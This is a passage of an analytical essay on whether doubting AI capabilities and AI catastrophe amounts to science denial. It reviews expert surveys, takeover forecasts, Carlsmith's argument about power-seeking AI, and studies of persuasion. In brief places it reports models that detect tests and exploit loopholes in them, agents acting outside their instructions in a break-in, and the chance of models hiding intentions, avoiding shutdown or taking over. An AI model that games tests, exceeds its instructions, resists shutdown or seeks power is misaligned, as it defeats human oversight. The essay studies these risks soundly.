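This is now false as a general claim about leading models, because much of the work in these tests is far from basic. But AI still fails at some things people find easy. A model can score well on advanced physics and still miss the second copy of a bug. Mounk admits that chatbots often invent a quotation when they can't find the one he half remembers.

Mounk's most extreme example is the New Yorker writer Jia Tolentino, who criticized AI for bias, made-up facts and its effect on lonely people, and admitted she had never used ChatGPT. Someone who hasn't tried a technology may underestimate it, but that isn't science denial, because a denier has to have seen the evidence. Several of Tolentino's complaints are about what AI does to people, and she could be right about those no matter how capable AI is.

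### "It's a stochastic parrot"

This phrase combines a claim about what language models can do with a claim about whether they understand. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the idea in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus listens in, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and begins to answer in place of one of them. This works for small talk. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't give useful advice because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

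If the story is a prediction that a model trained on text will fail on new problems, the evidence is now heavily against it. Nobody had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to copy, and the answers to the 50 physics problems were also new. A model that "only recombines" what it has read can still produce new things. Every proof in Lean combines steps allowed by a short list of rules, and some of those combinations settle questions that mathematicians couldn't answer for more than a century.

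But the story is also an argument about meaning. The octopus has no contact with bears or sticks, so Bender and Koller would say that it doesn't know what the words refer to, even if its advice happens to be good. A physics test score can't settle whether they're right, so someone who thinks that understanding requires a body, or experience of the world, can accept every result in this section and still say that Claude doesn't understand its own proof.

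Mounk tries to answer this by comparing a language model with the chess champion Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, calculated huge numbers of possible moves, while a language model predicts which move fits the patterns it has learned. Mounk thinks the model's method is closer to human intuition. The comparison shows that recognizing patterns can be part of great skill, but two players can choose the same move for very different reasons. One of his readers objected that language models have no lasting picture of the outside world to check their words against.

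Researchers can partly test that objection by looking inside a model. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a board. They found that the model's internal activity tracked the positions of the pieces, and that altering this activity changed the moves it predicted. So a system trained only to predict the next item can build a picture of what the items describe. But an Othello board is much simpler than the world, and philosophers can still disagree about whether such a picture amounts to understanding.

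Mounk's better point is that if a chatbot does work that used to take skilled people weeks, the change matters however the chatbot does it. A system's lack of understanding also doesn't make a dangerous ability safe, because an attacker could use good advice about weapons whether or not the system understood it.

### "There's no productivity gain"

For programmers, this is no longer a good summary of the evidence. The estimates vary widely, but most recent ones are positive, and even the cautious figure of 30% more releases would be a large gain. It's less clear whether the extra software is worth much to anyone. He and colleagues say their study doesn't show the value of the added code, and app users don't seem to be spending more time on the new apps.

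It's also unclear how far these gains have spread beyond programming. Mounk argues that companies have to reorganize before they can benefit from a technology as broad as AI, and that hospitals are slow to use it because of regulation and doctors' interests. That may be right, and it would explain why AI could be very capable before it made a whole economy much more productive. But the same explanation would fit if the gains never came, so it can't replace evidence of them. An economist who wants to see the gains in national statistics is asking for evidence that could appear.

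### Where the comparison with science denial fits

The comparison works best when results are public and easy to check. A flat-earther can watch the midnight sun in Antarctica, and a person who doubts the Riemann proof can download it. Someone who keeps inventing reasons to reject either result is no longer responding to evidence.

Some skeptics change their standards once AI meets them. A person might say that AI can't do real mathematics, then that it can't prove anything famous, and then that the proof doesn't count because a computer checked it. The best way to prevent this is to agree on the goal in advance, as mathematicians did by stating the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib before anyone had proved it. But people sometimes have good reasons to change a test. Cognition made its benchmark harder because models had improved, and reported the new scores alongside the old ones.

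The comparison works less well because AI's abilities are uneven. The Earth has one shape, so someone who gets it wrong is wrong about the whole question. But an AI skeptic can be right that a model misreads vague instructions and wrong that it can't do advanced physics. Calling that person a denier hides which claim is mistaken.

Facts about AI also go out of date much faster than facts about the climate. Someone who stopped reading about both two years ago has missed about 0.05°C of warming, at the current rate, but remembers chatbots that couldn't count the letters in "strawberry". Even specialists have trouble keeping up. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own results. Buzzard, who published the post on his blog, wrote that he probably wouldn't have believed it in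 2024, before the evidence changed his mind.

The most important difference is that companies control much of the evidence about AI. Climate scientists in many countries collect their own measurements, but only Anthropic decides who tests a model it hasn't released. The study by He and colleagues used data from a company they agreed not to name, so other researchers can't simply ask for the same records. A skeptic who refuses to believe a company's claims until outsiders have tested them is setting a standard the company could meet by giving outsiders access. By contrast, no honest study of second-hand smoke could have met Philip Morris's rule about weak statistical links.

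### Five statements, as of December 2026

1. **"The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is fake."** This is denial if the speaker knows about the checks and won't say what would change their mind. Someone who has only seen a headline may just remember how many earlier proofs were wrong.
2. **"AI can't do research-level calculations in physics."** This is outdated. The best model solved 49 of 50, though it would still be fair to doubt that AI can choose good research questions.
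3. **"AI tools make experienced programmers slower."** This is outdated as a general claim. It was a fair summary of METR's trial of early-2025 tools, and it may still be true of some people and projects. At the company that He and colleagues studied, light users of AI gained nothing, and the benefit in older code was too small to distinguish from chance.
4. **"Language models don't understand what they write."** This is reasonable doubt, because people disagree about what understanding is. It becomes a mistake if the speaker concludes that the models can't do the work.
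5. **"AI has produced much more code, but not much more software that people use."** This is reasonable doubt, and the app store figures support it. The speaker could also say what would prove them wrong, such as a clear rise in the use of new apps.

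## Is it denial to doubt forecasts and catastrophe?

Anyone can test what an AI system does today, but people have to wait to find out whether a forecast about AI was right. Denial means rejecting a well-established finding, so rejecting a forecast is denial only if the forecast is well established. Yampolskiy conceded as much in 2021, when he classed doubt about future systems as skepticism. But some forecasts deserve a great deal of trust, including many by climate scientists, so saying that nobody knows the future isn't enough to justify doubting one.

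### What AI researchers expect

The best-known survey of AI researchers dates from October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, invited about 18,500 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Of these, 2,778 answered, a response rate of 15%. Random groups of them got different versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity:

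| What is the chance of this happening... | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| because of future AI advances? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| because people can't control future advanced AI? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| because of future AI advances, within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet, as the second row shows, the group that considered only loss of control gave higher answers, probably because the wording brought a frightening story to mind.

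Wording also changed the answers about timing. One group's combined forecast was an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Another group, asked about every occupation instead of every task, put the even chance at 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which asking the question differently changed college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI by a factor of nearly a million, roughly the difference between 5% and one in 20 million.

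The low response rate is another weakness. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the results, objected that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey. Grace and colleagues had kept the invitation vague to avoid this, and they found no sign of a large bias. In the most extreme case, everyone who ignored the survey would have answered 0%, so the mean among everyone contacted would be about 2.4% and the median would be zero.

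Who is surveyed can matter more than the response rate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the first question before the event began. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times that of the researchers. People who attend an event about the end of humanity probably worry about it more than most, though the Harvard audience had also seen two more years of progress in AI.

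A report on the future of AI research by the scientific society AAAI (2025) included a survey of 475 people, two-thirds of them from universities and about a fifth students. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. This finding concerns one route to one kind of AI, although some people cite it as a verdict on AI's dangers. "Unlikely" can also leave a substantial chance, since Grace and colleagues used the word for probabilities between 10% and 40%. And the respondents were judging the methods of early 2025, before most of the results in the previous section.

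Newer surveys haven't produced agreement either. Grace's team repeated its survey in 2024 with 1,580 researchers, and AI Impacts' announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes their view in its title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a project, begun in June 2025, that surveys experts repeatedly and asks them to explain their forecasts. In the first three waves, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, so their answers were at least considered.

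At least 97% of climate papers that take a position agree that people are causing global warming. The closest figure in Grace's survey is 58%, the share of researchers who gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes from AI that outperforms people at everything. The other 42% gave less than 5%. In a smaller group, 55% thought that other people's worries about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. The largest share, 70%, wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

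### An IPCC for AI?

Governments get their climate science from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that reviews the published evidence. The nearest equivalent for AI is a report that grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated someone to an advisory panel.

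Like the IPCC, the AI experts leave policy to politicians and, as the law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes, make no specific recommendations. But the AI experts had full control over what they wrote, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. That makes the summaries slow to produce and hard for those governments to disown. The IPCC has also published reports for more than 30 years and has much more evidence to review.

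AI Governance Tracker's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes several findings that the experts treat as fairly firm. AI agents are riskier than chatbots because people have less chance to step in before a mistake does harm. Models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, and some exploit loopholes in the tests, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. As of February 2026, AI systems were not capable enough to cause a full loss of human control, though they were improving in the relevant ways.

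The experts describe other questions as open. Economists disagree about how many jobs AI will eventually replace, and early evidence showed no effect on total employment. The experts called AI's overall path "deeply uncertain", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. An IPCC report also contains plenty of uncertainty, but not about whether people are warming the planet. The AI experts have not reached a comparable conclusion about catastrophe, so a risk skeptic can accept their firm conclusions and still doubt that a catastrophe is coming.

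### Why climate forecasts deserve more trust

To forecast the climate, scientists have to predict how much greenhouse gas people will emit, which depends on economics and politics, and how much the planet will warm as a result, which depends on physics. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, checked these two predictions separately. They compared 17 projections, the oldest from 1970, with what happened up to 2017.

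They first compared the temperatures directly, and 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with the measurements. Of the other seven, four predicted too much warming and three too little.

Hausfather and colleagues then asked how much warming each model produced for a given push. Scientists call the push "forcing" and measure it in watts per square meter of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air gives a forcing of about 3.7, so the warming that a doubling implies is

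3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing).

Suppose a scientist expected forcing to rise by 1.5 and predicted 0.75°C of warming, but forcing rose by only 1.0 and the planet warmed by 0.5°C. The prediction was 50% too high, but the formula gives 1.85°C for both the prediction and the outcome, so the scientist had the physics right and overestimated emissions. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with what happened.

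Scientists still don't know exactly how sensitive the climate is, as RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, acknowledged in its account of the study. But anyone who now calls climate models worthless has to explain away nearly 50 years of successful predictions.

AI forecasters can do something like the first part of this work by estimating how much money and computing power companies will put into AI. But they have no equivalent of the physics, because no known law lets them calculate how much computing power it takes to automate a scientist's job, or how capable a system must be before people lose control of it. They instead extend trends, such as the one in METR's chart of the length of tasks AI can complete, and rely on judgment about whether those trends will continue.

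Trend lines can work well over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which participants forecast scores on five benchmarks. The median forecast was mostly right on the benchmarks that measured skills useful for AI research. But the participants were predicting scores a year ahead, on tests that already existed. Most of them also thought AI could lead to outcomes as bad as extinction, and their success with test scores is only weak evidence for that opinion.

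Climate scientists could improve their models after seeing how earlier ones had done, but if a forecast of extinction is correct, nobody will be alive to learn from it.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The most alarming recent forecasts rest largely on METR's study of how fast Anthropic's AI was improving. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's main estimate was that a combined test score for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

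METR also guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI's help with research, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It concluded that faster growth in computing power couldn't explain the change, but the public version omits the specific evidence for this, so outsiders can't check it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its old level. The arithmetic is roughly

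1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

Using METR's lowest figure instead of 1.9 gives an answer of 1.1, which would mean AI is barely speeding up research. Using its highest figure gives 2.5.

Lifland and colleagues now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than lose it. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

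They used several methods and got dates for the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. These dates are close, but several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic. Unlike the separate measurements of global warming, those methods could all be wrong because of one mistake about the company. One method also extrapolates from workers' own reports of how much AI helps them. Such reports may be unreliable, since the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

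Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, is even more worried. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months and wants companies to pause until they are much better at alignment and security. According to Forbes Australia, Christiano said in Toronto that month that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who used to expect slower progress, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

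In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a later median date for full automation, 2040.

| Who | What they forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | A takeover by AI | Possible within 6 to 12 months |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
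| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Even odds by 2040 |
| Researchers in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey | Machines that are better and cheaper at every task | Even odds by 2047 |

These people are forecasting different events, so the dates 2027 and 2040 make their views seem much further apart than they are. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI's abilities would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Lifland and colleagues gave 35% to 65% for a slightly earlier deadline. Someone who thinks Lifland's group is probably wrong about 2027 may still take the possibility seriously.

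### Who has been wrong before

AI enthusiasts have made bad forecasts since the field began. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer didn't beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997.

According to the AAAI report, many researchers learned from broken promises like these to avoid talking about the future, and they left that to outsiders such as Nick Bostrom. The field's history is a good reason to distrust grand predictions. But AI researchers who never mentioned catastrophe may have been protecting their reputations, so their silence was only weak evidence that they thought AI was safe.

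Lifland's group has been wrong in both directions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in detail how AI might automate its own research and become superintelligent in 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but thought a later date more likely than not. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%.

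In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the group thought that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, in even its most aggressive forecast, the chance of that much acceleration had been under 4%. These forecasters publish numbers, check them and change their minds, which deniers don't do. But others don't yet have to accept a forecast that moves this much on one new report.

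Skeptics' forecasts have been no better. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence and might sometimes get bored and prefer to discuss poetry, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

The researchers in the 2023 survey greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, though they weren't skeptics as a group. They gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, three years after the survey. In 2025, the most doubtful tenth of experts on the longitudinal panel gave AI at most a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040.

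An early success doesn't prove that a forecast was unreasonable, because an even chance by 2050 leaves some chance for 2026. One surprise in mathematics also doesn't mean that every other forecast was too slow. The same researchers thought it would be 17 years before a robot could wire a new house, and they may be right. But anyone who relied on AI being bad at mathematics, and had no plan for being wrong, would have had very little warning.

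### Why honest people can be so far apart

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and skilled forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Among those who didn't answer zero, the estimates ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. People can disagree this much without anyone refusing to look at the evidence.

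The philosopher Joe Carlsmith shows how in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he wrote in 2021. He split the argument for a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the chance of each one, supposing that the earlier ones had happened:

1. People become able to build AI that plans and acts strategically at a high level (65%).
2. They have strong incentives to build it (80%).
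3. Making such AI safe is much harder than making AI that is unsafe but still attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of these systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65%).
5. They end up permanently disempowering humanity (40%).
6. That is a catastrophe (95%).

Together these give

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Differences at each step compound, so someone who gave each step 90% would get 53%, while someone who gave each step 30% would get less than 0.1%. A long list of steps tends to push the answer down, and AI might cause a catastrophe in some way that isn't on the list. But the method shows where people disagree. AI's recent results are mostly evidence about the first step, and much less about the third and fifth.

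So doubting that AI will cause a catastrophe is ordinary disagreement and doesn't meet the first condition for denial. But some arguments for that doubt may still be denial. A person who has read METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in and still insists that AI agents never act outside their instructions is rejecting evidence about the past, even if their conclusion is about the future.

A risk skeptic can also set an impossible standard by accepting only an actual takeover as proof that one is possible, because that proof would come too late. It would be fairer to ask for an example of a model trying to avoid shutdown in ordinary use rather than in a test. People who are certain of doom can make the same mistake. If they think a model that misbehaves is dangerous and one that behaves well is hiding its intentions, no test could reassure them. A model could be hiding its intentions, but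 someone who suspects this should be able to say what would count as evidence against it.

### Uncertainty as a reason for caution

People who worry about catastrophe often reply that they don't need a consensus. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, notes that researchers' estimates of the probability of doom run from practically zero to near certainty. It argues that policymakers have to decide what to do even though nobody can find out the "objective" probability, and that if many knowledgeable people think the danger is substantial, it deserves "serious attention rather than dismissal as science fiction".

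Suppose one adviser puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% and another, equally credible, puts it at 20%. Someone who can't tell which is right should act as if the chance were about 10%, the average of the two. The higher figure accounts for almost all of that average, so disagreement among experts is a poor reason to relax.

A precaution is worth its price if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance of the disaster, *r* is the share of that chance that the precaution removes, *L* is the loss, and *C* is the cost of the precaution. If *p* is 10% and a precaution removes a tenth of the risk, it is worth buying when the disaster would cost more than 100 times as much as the precaution. At 0.1%, the disaster would have to cost more than 10,000 times as much. The loss from human extinction could easily meet either standard.

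The trouble with this argument is that if *L* is large enough, even a one-in-a-billion chance seems to justify almost any expense, so anyone who can imagine a disaster can demand large sums to prevent it. The argument therefore needs some reason to think that *p* isn't just made up. Carlsmith's steps and the incidents of 2026 provide some reason, but they don't establish a precise value for *p*.

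It also assumes that caution works, but a precaution can make things worse, in which case *r* is negative. For example, a pause might increase the danger if careful companies stop and careless ones don't. AI might also prevent other disasters or cure diseases, so *C* should include the benefits lost through delay. Even among the researchers who thought bad outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than good ones, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

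Researchers in the 2023 survey seem to have noticed this difference between precautions that demand little and those that demand a lot. Most wanted more safety research, but they were divided over speed. About 35% would have felt more optimistic if AI progressed more slowly over the next five years, 38% if it progressed faster, and 27% if it kept its current pace. Uncertainty alone justifies better tests of AI models, which demand little and would be useful even if the danger turned out to be small. A long pause needs a further argument, such as Lifland and colleagues' claim that companies aren't on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. The urgency of that claim depends on their forecast for 2027.

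### "No consensus" and "experts are worried"

Suppose two engineers inspect an old bridge, and one thinks it will hold a loaded truck and the other thinks it might collapse. They agree neither that the bridge is dangerous nor that it is safe, and a sensible driver wouldn't take their disagreement as permission to cross.

Researchers have not reached a consensus that AI will cause a catastrophe, but people who point this out sometimes argue as if researchers had agreed that it won't. That would require nearly all researchers to consider the chance negligible, and in a 2023 survey more than half put it at at least 5%. A risk skeptic who wants to show that AI is safe has to give reasons to expect that the danger won't arise or that people will be able to deal with it.

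The opposite mistake is to treat the experts' worry as proof of the danger. A researcher who gives a 5% chance of extinction thinks it probably won't happen, just as a doctor who orders a scan because of a 5% chance of cancer hasn't diagnosed cancer. More worried people wouldn't establish the danger, especially if they have all read the same few studies. Evidence that outsiders could check would make a stronger case, and METR could supply some by publishing what its report on Anthropic leaves out, if Anthropic allowed it.

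## Does calling people deniers change minds?

Calling someone a denier can be accurate and still persuade nobody. The user who had GPT-4 write *Capabilities Denial* assumed, without offering evidence, that "telling the public they are science deniers is useful". Psychologists have tested many ways of answering people who reject climate science or vaccines, and a few researchers have begun to test what changes beliefs about AI.

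### Two sets of remedies

GPT-4 produced four suggestions: expose misleading techniques such as cherry-picking, stress what experts agree on, address fears such as loss of control, and teach people to think critically about AI. None of them requires calling anyone a denier. The user would have written more about that label because they were frustrated that the public treats people who deny AI's abilities as the experts on those abilities. One commenter found the suggestions bland and too concerned with public relations, and thought an honest explanation succeeds if people understand the subject better, even if they like the explainer less.

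Five years earlier, Seth Baum had given much more detailed advice in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018). He prefers preventing false beliefs to correcting them, because people often keep relying on a false belief after it has been corrected. He describes experiments in which people read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire, then learned there had been no such chemicals. They accepted the correction but still blamed the chemicals when they explained the fire.

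One way to prevent false beliefs is to teach prominent people about superintelligence before they make up their minds. Baum models this on the effort to teach television weather forecasters about climate science. Forecasters study weather, not climate, but viewers rely on them for both. Journalists likewise ask AI researchers about superintelligence even if the researchers have never studied it.

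Another strategy Baum discusses is to damage the reputations of prominent people who keep making false claims. This is the closest he comes to recommending a label. His main example is Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2018 that as far as he knew nobody was trying to build artificial general intelligence. Baum had counted 45 such projects, including one at Pinker's university. He suggested spreading the message "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI", a play on the title of Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now*.

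Baum's best evidence for this approach is a field experiment by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. They wrote to a random group of American state legislators, warning that fact-checkers could damage their reputations and their chances of re-election. Those legislators were then significantly less likely to make false statements. But the experiment shows only that they became more careful about what they said. Their beliefs may not have changed. Calling someone a denier also differs from fact-checking because it judges the person rather than a particular statement.

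Baum also saw drawbacks. People building powerful AI may stop listening to safety advice from someone who has attacked them in public, and a professional contrarian may enjoy the attention.

His preference for prevention is also hard to act on, because he counts a claim as misinformation if it later turns out to be false, even if nobody can tell yet. People can't prevent a false belief without knowing which belief is false. His advice therefore works for the claim that nobody is trying to build AGI, which anyone could check, but not for the claim that superintelligence would be safe.

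### Telling people that experts agree

The best-tested remedy on GPT-4's list is to tell people about a scientific consensus. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. A single message raised people's estimates of how much scientists agree by 0.55 standard deviations, but raised belief in the facts by only 0.12.

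Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, ran the same experiment on 10,527 people. They randomly chose some participants to read that 97% of climate scientists agree that people are changing the climate. Before reading anything, participants put the figure at about 85% on average. The table gives each effect in standard deviations and as the share of the comparison group that a typical reader of the message would score above, assuming answers follow a bell curve. That share would be 50% if the message had no effect.

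| Outcome | Effect | Share of comparison group below a typical reader |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientists' agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that people cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The effect is smaller for outcomes less directly related to the message, and the evidence leans slightly against any direct effect on support for action. The participants weren't a representative sample, since about two-thirds had university degrees. But people who distrusted climate scientists started with lower estimates, and the message corrected more of their errors. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants and found no evidence that such messages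 backfire, though they may irritate some conservatives.

The results for vaccines are less encouraging. The experiments in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by around ten percentage points, but gave no evidence that this increased their support for vaccination.

Većkalov and colleagues also tested a message closer to what an AI campaigner could say. They added the statement that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, but this did not make people more worried or more willing to support action. This may be because most participants had already guessed roughly the right figure, or because 88% is too low to persuade, since even a little disagreement among scientists can weaken a message.

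Agreement about AI catastrophe is far lower than 88%. Only 58% of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Experts also disagree about what to worry about most. When *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked them to pick their top three concerns for the next five years, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%.

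The research on consensus messages therefore doesn't carry over to AI catastrophe. It may carry over to some of AI's abilities, such as proving theorems, where specialists have checked the results and accept them. Claiming a consensus that doesn't exist might still change minds. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* reports an experiment in which some people read that 97% of climate scientists agreed and others read that only 63% did. Beliefs moved with perceived agreement, even though the 63% figure was far too low. But campaigners who exaggerate agreement about AI would be spreading misinformation themselves.

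### Warning people about misleading arguments

Psychologists use the term "inoculation" for warning people about a misleading argument before they meet it. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, a message about the scientific consensus lost most of its effect when people also saw a real petition claiming that scientists disagreed. Warning people about such tactics beforehand preserved up to two-thirds of the effect.

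Larger tests give less reason for confidence. Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, tried six strategies on 6,816 people and found almost no evidence that any of them protected people from real climate disinformation. It is also unclear how long the effect of a warning lasts, since 35 of the 42 studies combined in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* measured it immediately.

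Exposing a misleading technique can also help after someone has used it. *A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake* gives the example of a vaccine opponent who says that vaccines should be 100% safe. Someone could reply that this expectation is impossible because no medicine is 100% safe, or could explain how safe vaccines are. In experiments, Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch found that both kinds of reply helped and that neither was better overall.

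These replies are aimed at the audience. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* explains that its experiments left out committed deniers because they rarely change their minds. So even good results from this research don't show how to persuade committed deniers.

Unlike a consensus message, a warning about bad arguments doesn't require experts to agree about catastrophe. A teacher can explain why "it just predicts the next word" doesn't show what a model can do, and also why a chief executive's fear doesn't show that a catastrophe is coming. Some evidence suggests that warnings work against exaggerated alarm. In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, O’Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026) tested a warning about extreme climate posts with 521 participants. The warning made people see such posts as more manipulative, by 0.68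 standard deviations, whatever their politics.

But a careless warning could teach people to dismiss good criticism. Someone who has learned that "AI deniers cherry-pick failures" might accuse the Michigan study of Epic's sepsis alarm of cherry-picking, even though it examined more than 38,000 hospitalizations.

### The word "denier"

No published experiment seems to have tested the effect of the word "denier" by giving people the same argument with and without it. The closest evidence comes from research on insults and other labels.

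Till, Niederkrotenthaler and Naderer (2025), in *Effects of a Video of Science Rejection by a Social Media Influencer*, randomly assigned 470 adults to five groups. Four groups watched an influencer reject medical science, and the fifth watched something unrelated. One of the four groups saw comments under the influencer's video that corrected the facts, one saw personal attacks on the influencer, one saw both, and one saw no comments. People tended to find the factual comments more informative and trustworthy, but the comments made no clear difference to their attitudes towards science. Most participants already liked science, and with fewer than 100 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

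*Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* describes another set of experiments, and its title states the finding. This is evidence that a harsh tone neither wins arguments nor ruins them.

A closer parallel is the label "conspiracy theory". *Online communication as a window to conspiracist worldviews* cites experiments by Michael Wood in which calling a claim a conspiracy theory didn't reduce belief in it. The paper's own study of online comments found that people who believed in conspiracies avoided the label for their own views, and many called it a slur for shutting out dissent.

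Comparing AI skeptics to flat-earthers or climate deniers is an analogy, and analogies may be less persuasive than plain explanations. *How do you argue with a science denial meme?* (Little and Sulik, 2025) tested replies to a question popular with opponents of evolution, "If people evolved from monkeys, why are there still monkeys?" Some replies explained the mistake, and others applied the same faulty logic to a different example. Americans who accepted evolution and Americans who denied it rated the explanations as clearer and more persuasive than the analogies. Comparing someone to a flat-earther may be even less persuasive than the study's analogies, because it is partly about the person and not just the argument.

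Even a reader who accepts the label "AI denier" may not know what it means. In *Science Denial*, Contessa (2025) argues that the term "science denial" covers several things that people often confuse. "AI denier" has the same problem, since writers have used it for people who think AI is weak, people who think it is safe, and people who want to stop data centers from being built.

### Experiments on beliefs about AI

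Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI already causes. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short summaries about extinction, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group saw none. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

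The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was some sign of distraction, but it narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of tests they had run. In the third experiment, with 4,800 people, the difference was 0.11 in the other direction, which could easily be chance. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

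This is good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't make an ordinary person forget about bias or deepfakes. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it doesn't show how the warnings affect research funding or regulators' attention. A government office with ten staff can't work full-time on both problems, even if all ten care about both.

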